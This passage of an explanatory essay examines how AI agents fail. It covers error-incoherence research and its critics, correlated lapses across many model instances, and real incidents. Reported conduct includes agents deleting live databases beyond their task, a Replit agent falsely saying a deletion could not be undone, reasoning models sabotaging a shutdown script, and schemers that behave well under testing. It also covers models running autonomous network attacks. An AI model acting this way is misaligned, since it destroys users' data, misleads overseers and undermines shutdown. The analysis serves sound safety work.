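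A clearer trend came from an artificial task. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that learns to act as an optimizer first learns the right goal or how to pursue a goal steadily. They used a mathematical function of four variables, which can be pictured as a long, narrow valley with a single lowest point. A hand-written program walked downhill from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 small steps each time. The researchers trained small neural networks of the same type as language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to predict each step of these walks as a string of digits. Each network then walked for 2,048 steps using its own predictions.

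Larger networks had much less bias, but their variance shrank more slowly. They learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. This suggests that capable systems would fail more often through inconsistent behavior than by consistently pursuing the wrong goal. But the training walks all led to the correct lowest point, so the networks had no opportunity to learn a wrong goal. The researchers also ran the networks without randomness, so the variance is between walks from different starting points, not between repeated attempts at the same walk.

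### Averaging out the randomness

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether averaging answers reduces error-incoherence. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the variance, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same, so error-incoherence fell. This averaging is another form of the majority vote in the example of models A and B.

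Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets models reason for longer, had a weaker effect. It improved accuracy, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers think a larger budget may give models more room to notice and undo mistakes. Natural variation in reasoning length had a much bigger effect, with error-incoherence rising as models reasoned for longer.

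Averaging suits exam questions because nothing happens until the answers are combined. The researchers point out that an agent that has deleted a file or sent a payment usually cannot go back and try again. One could still ask several instances to propose an action and carry out only the majority's choice, but that takes more computation at every step, and a long task may have thousands of steps.

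### The dispute over the word "incoherent"

The paper drew sharp criticism on LessWrong, most fully in a post called *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. The post first objects to the word "incoherence", which most people would take to mean that an agent cannot stick to a plan or purpose. The paper instead measured the share of error that comes from variance. By that definition, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

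The critic also objected that the ratio doesn't reflect the size of the error, so a high score isn't reassuring if the model is superhuman and hostile. He thought the abstract emphasized the wrong results, because coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most comparisons. In Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

The critic also thought the paper had ruled out schemers by assumption. Schemers are systems that behave well during testing and wait for a chance to pursue an aim of their own. The researchers answered that a schemer fits their definition of bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody intended. That is true by definition, but the experiments still wouldn't reveal a schemer. It would have no reason to give itself away on a chemistry question, so its errors on GPQA would be ordinary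 errors, whatever their error-incoherence. On the safety questions, it would give the answer its developers hoped for.

The critic also argued that the results would not support the conclusions about future AI systems even if every trend pointed the same way. The smaller networks in the valley experiment had a large bias because they were too weak to follow the path, the critic said, not because they had the wrong goal. Similarly, a consistent mistake on exam questions need not come from a wrong goal. The researchers defended the extrapolation by saying that trends in error have often held from toy systems up to very capable models. But even if these trends hold, they may measure something other than goals.

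A better argument for the ratio's relevance is that a system that plans very well toward a wrong goal should find much the same best plan each time, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures would then be some evidence that a system is not like this. But good planners sometimes randomize on purpose. A footballer taking penalties should vary which side he shoots to, even though he always wants to score. The argument also assumes that the tests include situations where the wrong goal would affect the system's behavior.

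In a comment under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher also acknowledged that the team had not studied how many errors models make or whether errors within a single attempt are correlated, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

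Hägele and colleagues then revised their paper, which now calls the measure "error-incoherence". Their summary on Anthropic's alignment blog describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and treats the rise on long tasks as their most robust finding. The renaming is incomplete, since a heading in the paper still states that larger and more intelligent systems are "sometimes more incoherent". The more substantial change is that the main result now concerns reasoning length, whereas the hot mess theory was about intelligence.

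### The same answers on other measures

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, October 2026) made the sharpest technical criticism after re-examining the raw data. It criticizes the version of the formula for multiple-choice questions, which measures error by the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. When a model answers with a single letter, that letter gets a probability of almost 1 and the others get about one in a trillion, so that the logarithm stays finite. The average answer is a geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities from all the attempts and takes a root.

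This kind of average exaggerates small majorities. If nine attempts split four, three and two among three options, the average answer puts about 95% of its weight on the option with four votes. When that option is the right one, the bias almost vanishes, and the formula counts nearly all the error as variance. Graham and colleagues made up some sets of nine answers to one question and scored them with the original code:

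| How the nine answers split | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Eight right, one wrong | 1.000 |
| Four right, three for one wrong option and two for the other | 0.997 |
| Three for each option | 0.940 |
| One right, eight for the same wrong option | 0.125 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores higher than one that answers at random. On this version, Model B in the earlier example would score about 1 rather than 0.9.

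Error-incoherence over a whole test can also rise when a model slips less often. It is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions, with 10 attempts at each. A weak model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 questions and slips once on each of the other 60. It has 460 wrong answers, of which 60 are slips, so its error-incoherence is about 0.13. A stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to only 5 questions and slips once on each of 50 others. It has 100 wrong answers, of which 50 are slips, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. This is almost four times as high, because the stronger model makes far fewer consistent mistakes.

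Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the hardest fifth of MMLU:

- the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if they are all the same and grows as they spread out;
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree;
- how often an attempt differs from the model's most common answer;
- how often the model gets wrong a question that it usually gets right.

All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The results for GPQA were the same. So larger models were steadier in the ordinary sense, even on the hardest questions.

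These findings don't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who intended their ratio to describe what kind of errors a model makes, separately from how many. But they do undermine reading the ratio as a measure of how erratic a model is. The finding on reasoning length holds up better. Models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, which should lower the ratio, but the ratio rose.

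### Preferences that become more orderly

Error-incoherence can only be measured where there is a right answer, so it provides little evidence about goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences instead and found a trend opposite to the one the hot mess theory predicts. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented pairs of these outcomes to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because the order can influence the choice.

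Larger models chose more decisively, and their choices were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is the pattern a money pump exploits. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes were circular, compared with the 25% expected if a model decided each of the three comparisons by tossing a coin.

The researchers also checked whether a utility function could represent the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

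P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 2 and 1 and each has a spread of 1, that value is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the formula predicts that the model will choose the first outcome about 76% of the time. The formula fitted larger models better, which Mazeika and colleagues took as evidence that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

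The results show that stated choices become more consistent with each other, but it is much less clear whether they amount to values. The formula treats disagreement between repeated answers as noise around a fixed utility, so it can fit a model well even when the model gives different answers to the same question. The question format also does not let a model decline to choose. The woman who preferred neither flat would have to name one, so her preferences would look complete when they are not.

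Graham and colleagues describe several studies that point to similar problems. Khan and colleagues added a neutral option to forced choices between saving people from different countries, and GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Ajayi and colleagues made controlled edits to the options. A model that prefers A to B should still prefer A when it has more of whatever made it attractive, but models at every level of capability often did not. Trhlik and colleagues found that the values a model expresses depend heavily on the task it is doing, and Zhou and Ackerman found that stated preferences do not predict behaviour on real tasks. This last result matters most for the standard argument, because an AI system that ranks outcomes consistently but doesn't act on the ranking is not a stable optimizer.

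### Models from 2026

Graham and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but used a different measure from the hot mess experiments. They argue that a coherent model can give conflicting answers because the question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference. In one well-known experiment, reasoning models often sabotaged a script that was going to shut them down before they had finished their tasks, which looked like a drive for self-preservation. Most of the sabotage disappeared when other researchers made it clear in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing.

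To avoid both problems, the team wrote 175 short, clear questions with high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. In one, a user asks whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. The team asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into positions that one sincere agent could not hold together. The 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 distinct positions per question, with each position weighted by how often it occurred. Depending on the model, the answers took the same position every time on 71% to 94% of the questions.

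Models that researchers had deliberately corrupted by training them on narrow data were far less consistent. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI systems. One was trained on code with hidden security flaws. When asked about its unintended goals, it claimed in one answer to strive for maximum power and in another to want to make the world a better place. A second model, trained on facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer with Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. These inconsistencies weaken the case for treating the models as examples of a coherent harmful character. Some of the least consistent models had also lost mathematical ability, so general damage may explain part of their inconsistency. Mixing in an equal amount of harmless data restored consistency in the models trained on politically slanted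 data.

The mainstream models' high scores also need a caveat, because the researchers chose questions on which a well-trained assistant should have a settled position. They acknowledge that this may favour models trained to take that position. They also gave the models no tools and switched off long reasoning in most cases, whereas Hägele and colleagues found the greatest error-incoherence in long chains of reasoning and action. On real agent tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency even in models from mid-2026. A model can evidently hold steady views about drunk driving and still succeed on a booking task one day and fail it the next.

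### From error-incoherence to disasters

How many harmful errors an AI system makes depends on how often it acts and how often it errs, and error-incoherence measures neither. The ratio also doesn't account for how bad an error is. In SWE-bench, a failed test counts the same whether the fault would misplace a button or expose a hospital's records.

Knowing whether errors come from variance or bias helps people choose safeguards. If most come from variance, a second attempt or a vote will catch many of them, provided it happens before the system acts. If most come from bias, repetition will catch few of them, and it is better to find the kind of task that goes wrong and keep the system away from it. Even errors that are random within one instance's work may coincide across many instances if they share a trigger, so a vote among copies gives less protection than the arithmetic for model B suggests.

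Thirty attempts per question are also far too few to detect rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a thousand attempts at a task, the probability of seeing it in 30 attempts is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. An average over a large test can be accurate and still miss such a failure. Model A's failures are easier to find, because trying each task once reveals all of them.

The most important limit on this result is that the training objective may itself be wrong. Hägele and colleagues split bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, because a correct exam answer or a passed test is close to what people want. Elsewhere it can be large, as it was for the boat-racing system that circled to collect points. As models become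 more capable, the variance and the first gap should shrink, while the second gap stays as large as the developers' mistake in choosing the objective. The researchers worry that the second gap would then dominate the error. Stronger models would then fail more consistently, and error-incoherence would fall toward 0.

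## How could lapses add up to a catastrophe?

Hägele and colleagues predict that very capable AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour that serves no goal. Industrial accidents range from a worker losing a finger to the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. How much harm a lapse does depends on what the system has the power to do at that moment and how many other instances lapse with it.

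### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose that an agent lapses with probability *p* on each task and that its lapses are independent of one another. The chance that it gets through *n* tasks without a lapse is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one lapse is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one lapse is about 10% over 1,000 tasks, 63% over 10,000 and more than 99% over 50,000. At this rate, a company that ran a million tasks a day would have about 100 lapses daily.

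Testing puts an upper limit on *p*, but a loose one. If an agent passes *n* tests without a lapse, statisticians usually take the highest plausible rate to be the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time. That rate solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and for small *p* it is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. 10,000 clean tests therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. At a million tasks a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 lapses a day, though the true rate could be much lower, or even zero. To bring the limit down to one lapse a day, the developer would need about three million tests without a lapse.

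Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, ran into this problem by accident. To study how small language models explain tool failures, he gave them a tool that failed at random, at eight set rates from one call in 5 to one call in 10,000. At the three lowest rates the tool never failed in any run, so he had to force failures to have something to study. A tester who didn't know the set rates would have concluded from those runs that the tool never failed.

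The limit of 3/*n* also assumes that the tests resemble real use. In real use, an agent comes across half-finished files, contradictory instructions and expired passwords, and a test designer will anticipate only some of these problems.

### When one lapse is enough

Most of those 300 daily lapses would do little harm. A lapse becomes serious when the action has wide reach, takes effect before anyone can stop it, and is hard to undo. An agent with access to a company's live systems can easily take such an action.

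On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. He said the agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The volume held both the live database and the recent backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental firms could not find records for people who had come to pick up their cars.

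In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, the cloud company that stored the data, explains how this was possible. The agent found an access token on the user's computer, and the token opened everything in the account, although a much narrower one would have been enough for the work. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but there was no such delay for a program that sent the request directly to Railway's servers, as the agent did.

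PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules. When Crane later asked it to explain what it had done, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and newspapers called the list a confession. The list is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model writes a plausible explanation of its past actions the same way it writes anything else.

The loss looked permanent, but Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and had recovered the data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit also deleted a database, belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on all changes, then told him that he could not restore it. A Replit vice president said in IT Brew's *How to spot rogue database behavior* (2025) that a single click would have restored it.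 The false report was a second lapse, and it could have done more damage than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up.

In a case from October 2026, the makers of the Swedish edition of the television show *The Challenge* permanently lost the finished edit of a whole season. The backup system had also failed, so they had to cut the season again from the raw footage. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays a newspaper's claim that an AI agent with access to the production server deleted the edit, while the broadcaster blames human error.

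People make these mistakes too. A technology executive told IT Brew that a colleague accidentally deleted 85 terabytes around 2012 and that backups saved them. Companies therefore have long experience of recovering from lapses that destroy data. But backups can't bring back people killed by an explosion or by an epidemic that starts with an escaped virus. Acts on that scale usually need several people or devices to confirm them, so one lapse should not be enough, but it might be if an operator removed those checks to let an agent work faster. Suppose an agent made 1,000 such decisions a day and lapsed on one in a million. The chance of at least one lapse within a year would be 1 − 0.999999³⁶⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 31%.

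### A million copies on the same day

Most large systems can withstand a few failures at once. Electricity grid operators, for example, plan for the grid to keep running if any one large power station suddenly fails, but they can't do this for fifty failing together. Many lapses are therefore more likely to cause a catastrophe if they happen together than if they are spread over years.

Suppose a million instances of a model are running, each has a one-in-a-million chance of lapsing on any given day, and a disaster requires 1,000 lapses on the same day. On average, there will be one lapse a day. If the lapses are independent, a day with ten would come about once in 25,000 years. The probability of a day with 1,000 has more than 2,500 zeros after the decimal point, so it will effectively never happen.

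Now suppose instead that the instances lapse only on one day in 10,000, when something gives each of them a 1% chance of lapsing. The average rate for each instance is still one in a million a day, because 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000. But on such a day about 10,000 instances lapse together, ten times as many as it takes to cause the disaster. The chance of at least one such day is 1 − 0.9999³⁶⁵, or about 3.6%, within a year and about 31% within ten years.

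The trigger could be an ordinary event. A payment service might go down and return an error message that no instance has seen before, a widely used website might publish a misleading instruction, or the company that runs the model might change a sentence in the system prompt. The instances don't communicate, and none of them needs a goal that outlasts its current job. But they have the same weights, so they tend to mishandle the same odd situation in the same way. Random errors average out across copies because they are independent, while a shared trigger can cause many copies to make the same error at once.

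*Error-incoherence* would not reveal this. An instance that meets the trigger still acts correctly 99 times out of 100, so it scores 0.99 on that task and its errors look almost purely random. A majority vote among three copies would cut the 10,000 lapses to about 300, as long as nobody acts before the vote. But if the trigger made 60% of copies lapse, the vote would go wrong about 65% of the time.

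*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a real case in which averaging failed. The study had small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities and averaged the answers of 30 copies. For any one question, the copies' answers scattered independently around a common value, as theory assumes. But that value was wrong, so averaging reduced the error by a median of only about 1% to 2%. If the answers had been unbiased, the reduction would have been between 57% and 85%.

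The record of the model with the trigger would also look better for a long time. The model with independent lapses has one almost every day, so its owner hears about them and can try to fix the cause. The model with the trigger has a 96% chance of no lapses in its first year, and its owner would wait 27 years on average for the first one. Ten thousand tests in one afternoon wouldn't help, because they sample only one day. By the rule of 3/*n*, it would take 30,000 days without a lapse, or about 82 years, to show that the trigger comes no more than once in 10,000 days.

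A tester who guessed the trigger and staged it in 300 tests would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lapse. Finding a shared trigger therefore depends much more on imagining the right situation than on running more tests.

These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how often such triggers occur or how many simultaneous lapses would cause a disaster. The result also depends on counting a whole day's lapses together. If the 10,000 lapses came evenly through the day, the thousandth would come after about two hours and 24 minutes. Someone might notice and stop the model before then, but not if all the lapses came in the same minute.

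### Do different models make the same mistakes?

If hospitals, banks and power companies all used different models, a trigger might affect only one of them. How much this would help depends on whether the models tend to go wrong in the same situations.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

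The comparison with random choice exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two students who had never met would also match more than a third of the time. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend toward greater similarity, though. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied 130 models and adjusted for the agreement that comes from being right. Their measure is

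(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on about 81% by chance, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity score is (0.90 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.47. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with similarly capable models from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend. Like most of Kim and colleagues' evidence, the finding comes from multiple-choice tests.

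Similar errors across models can matter in practice. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected from 20 independent rankings. Part of the gap is legitimate, since good rankings should all reject an unsuitable applicant, but the example shows how 20 firms' decisions can amount to only a few independent ones.

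*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Most of the models were often wrong together, and the vote gave no way to tell which model to trust.

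Measuring the similarity of pairs of models can also hide the danger that all the models fail at once. Suppose three models answer four questions. In one version, all three fail question 1, and each also fails one other question that the others get right. In another version, no model fails question 1, and a different pair fails each of the other three questions. In both versions, every model fails two questions and every pair fails exactly one question together, but all three fail together only in the first. If a disaster happens only when all three fail, comparing models two at a time can't distinguish a dangerous set from a harmless one.

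Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted from their pairwise similarity. That is only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Chen also found more joint failures than predicted on programming tasks, but the exact size of the excess is uncertain.

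Software engineers have known for decades that separately written programs can fail together. Some critical systems run several programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification, and combine their outputs by vote. Knight and Leveson showed in an experiment that such programs often failed on the same inputs, because the programmers misread the same ambiguous instructions and made similar choices. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested the same idea with 12 language models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the gain was less than 30% of what independent failures would have allowed. Inspecting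 the code by hand, the researchers also found that failures that looked different often had the same underlying cause.

There is at least one exception to the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored several models on 62 tasks, and the two best, Claude and Gemini, were the least alike. Their errors had a correlation of 0.12, while a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. So people can find models whose errors are nearly independent, but they have to measure this on the work in question and cannot assume it because the models come from different companies.

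All of this evidence concerns wrong answers on tests. The risk of catastrophe depends on how often agents from different companies take the same harmful action when they face the same unusual event, and nobody has measured that. The test results make such coincidences more plausible but don't show how common they are.

### Accidents with a common cause

A shared cause has already brought down millions of machines running ordinary software. CrowdStrike makes a security program that runs on its customers' Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small configuration file, which made the program look for a 21st value in a list of 20. The computers crashed, and crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate 8.5 million computers had already failed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations,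 and emergency call lines went down in parts of the United States.

CrowdStrike's own analysis, published that August, shows that a clean record can hide a fault. The fault had been in the program for months, but earlier files of the same kind had worked without trouble because none of them needed the 21st value. The new file did need it, and an automatic check approved the file because the check was designed on the wrong assumption that the value existed.

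The outage still fell far short of a catastrophe. It affected less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, and the failed machines mostly just stopped. Technicians knew how to repair them, though often only by hand, one machine at a time. An agent that lapses may do something worse than stop, since it can delete, send or switch things while it goes wrong. If the damage hit the systems technicians needed for repairs, recovery could take much longer.

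The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so events follow one another too quickly for people to work out what is happening. His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control room light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled, so people have time to correct most mistakes.

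Agents can make loosely coupled systems more tightly coupled. A human employee at PocketOS might have asked a colleague about the credential and waited for an answer. The agent needed only seconds, and the person in charge learned of the problem when it was over. Agents that act on one another's results with no person in between would also leave people little time to step in. Perrow also doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each device adds complexity and may encourage people to run the system closer to its limits.

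Other researchers replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers are both complex and tightly coupled, yet seldom have serious accidents, because their staff train constantly and anyone can call a halt. Perrow's theory also gives no figure for the frequency or size of accidents. The Three Mile Island accident itself destroyed a reactor but caused no known deaths. The theory is a good reason to expect surprises from networks of fast agents, but a much weaker one to expect catastrophes.

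In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a scenario in which society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many failed together. A shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack, then causes a few systems to fail because the situation no longer resembles the ones they learned from. Their failures make the situation even less familiar, so more systems fail, and frightened people add mistakes of their own.

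In Christiano's cascade, each failure can trigger the next, whereas in the example of the million instances the trigger came from outside and its size was fixed. His version also includes systems that seek influence, behave well only while it benefits them, and turn on people once the shock makes recovery unlikely. Those systems need something like a lasting goal, but the cascade itself doesn't require one, because a system can fail simply because its situation is strange.

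A small cascade of this kind happened on the American stock market on 6 May 2010. Trading programs that shared no aim reacted to one another's sales, and prices fell by several percent within minutes. Then the exchange's software paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The pause was enough because prices could go back up, but a cascade that destroyed equipment would be harder to reverse.

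### Would different models, slower releases or limits on agents help?

Using several models instead of one reduces the risk of disaster only if each model runs too few instances to cause the disaster alone. In the example of the million instances, suppose that two models each run half of them, and that each model has its own trigger on one day in 10,000. Either trigger would cause 5,000 lapses, which is still more than enough for a disaster, so the yearly chance of one rises from 3.6% to about 7%. With 25 models of 40,000 instances each, one trigger would cause only 400 lapses. Three models would have to meet their triggers on the same day to cause a disaster, and the chance of that is less than one in a million a year.

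Even then, a few triggers shared across models can undo most of the benefit. If one trigger in 20 affected all 25 models at once, the yearly chance would be about 0.18%, roughly 2,000 times higher than if the triggers were independent. There may not be 25 separate models to choose from if the market depends on a handful of underlying ones, as Amodei fears it may.

People can also use different models to check one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Chen found that, at equal quality, a mix of dissimilar models beats repeated answers from one model. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that the models' independence has to be measured again after every update, and that adding checkers won't catch a mistake in the instructions they all received. When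 Goel and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers were more generous to models that made the same kinds of mistake as they did. A checker may therefore accept an agent's lapse because it tends to make the same kind of mistake itself.

Staged release means giving a new version to a small group first and to everyone else only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike sent its file to every affected customer at once, and afterwards promised to release such files in stages. If a new version of the model lapsed 1% of the time from its first day, a trial with 10,000 instances would produce about 100 lapses, enough to notice but too few to cause the disaster. But a two-week trial has only about a 0.14% chance of including the one day in 10,000 on which a dormant trigger appears.

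A trial can also miss a fault that is there from the start if nobody is measuring it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had tested the update on a small group of users beforehand, and that the results looked good because those users seemed to like it.

Limiting what agents can do protects against lapses whatever their cause, whether an agent was unlucky, misread its instructions or met a trigger that a million other instances also met. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway made every deletion reversible for 48 hours, including those that programs request directly. Abdelwahab also recommends access tokens that give access only to what the task requires, and a separate environment for experiments.

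A delay works especially well against correlated failures, because many similar requests at once are easy to spot. If 10,000 agents ask to delete their companies' databases on the same day, and each deletion waits for 48 hours, someone has two days to notice the queue. A delay does less against quiet damage, such as wrong figures that agents write into a database a few at a time, because the backups may contain the same wrong figures by the time anyone looks. Poor work that every copy repeats poses this quieter kind of danger.

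Limits protect only the routes they cover. Railway already had a 48-hour delay before the PocketOS deletion, but the agent used a route without it. People also give up limits for convenience. Doug Gilbert, chief information officer of the technology company Sutherland, told IT Brew that some people remove ordinary controls when they start working with AI agents. Some actions are too urgent to delay. A grid operator has to disconnect a failing line within seconds, so an agent doing this job can't wait for a second opinion. The operator could instead limit the total number of lines that the agent's instances may disconnect in one minute. A limit on each instance alone would not prevent a disaster, because in a correlated failure many instances could disconnect lines at once while each stayed within its own limit.

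## Can a short episode of goal pursuit do lasting harm?

A system that plans a harmful act has to stick to the plan only until the act is done. A burglar is in the same position. He needn't want jewellery all his life, but he has to keep to his plan until he has left the house, and he has to leave before anyone stops him. An episode of goal pursuit is a limited stretch in which a system plans and acts toward an outcome nobody authorised. Whether one succeeds depends on three lengths of time:

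- pursuit time, which is how long the system stays on the plan;
- project time, which is how long the harmful project takes it;
- response time, which is how long people take to notice, work out what is happening and stop it.

A plan succeeds if the system finishes it before losing track of the goal and before people stop it. Suppose the plan takes 10 hours. A system that stays on it for only 6 hours fails, while one that stays on it for 12 hours succeeds unless people stop it within 10. Staying on it for 12 years would make no difference to that attempt. A lasting goal matters more after a failure, because a stable optimizer would try again after people stopped it. For the harm to last, people must also be unable to undo it.

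### How long can a system stay on a plan?

The best available measure is the time horizon, from METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents work on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task it should complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes for each.

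*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that proposed the measure, reported a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. It also found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the true figure could be much higher. In June it also published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

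The researchers think the growth came mainly from greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reliability and adapting to mistakes are close to execution coherence, which Carlsmith counts among the conditions for a rogue plan. But a time horizon measures skill as well as persistence, since an agent can fail a task because it doesn't know how to do it. The tasks are also software jobs that people assigned, so the results indicate how long an agent could keep a harmful project going but not how often it would start one.

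### How long does an attack take?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure longer attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps. Edge Briefing AI's *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously* reports AISI's estimate that a human professional would need about 20 hours. Bowley's (2026) *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* gives 14 hours.

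In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These results roughly fit METR's figure, because a model with a horizon of 16 hours or more should complete a 20-hour project about half the time.

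Individual attempts varied a great deal. Bowley notes that the best run of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 22 steps and its worst only 11. He calculated that at April's success rate, Mythos Preview would need three or four runs to succeed once, so a human expert would be cheaper and more reliable. That is a good point about criminals choosing whom to hire, but it matters less for an attack that nobody ordered, because no one is choosing between a model and a human expert.

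Unreliable systems can also try again. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is about 97%. At 60%, three attempts give a 94% chance. On a real network, though, a failed attempt might set off an alarm and make the next one harder. AISI also gave its models explicit instructions and access to the simulated network, and an agent outside a test would have neither.

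Human hours can't be compared directly with defenders' response time, which is measured in elapsed time, because agents can work faster than people and hundreds of them can share a project. In July 2026, agents broke into a real company's systems, which made it clearer how the agents' and defenders' times compare in practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

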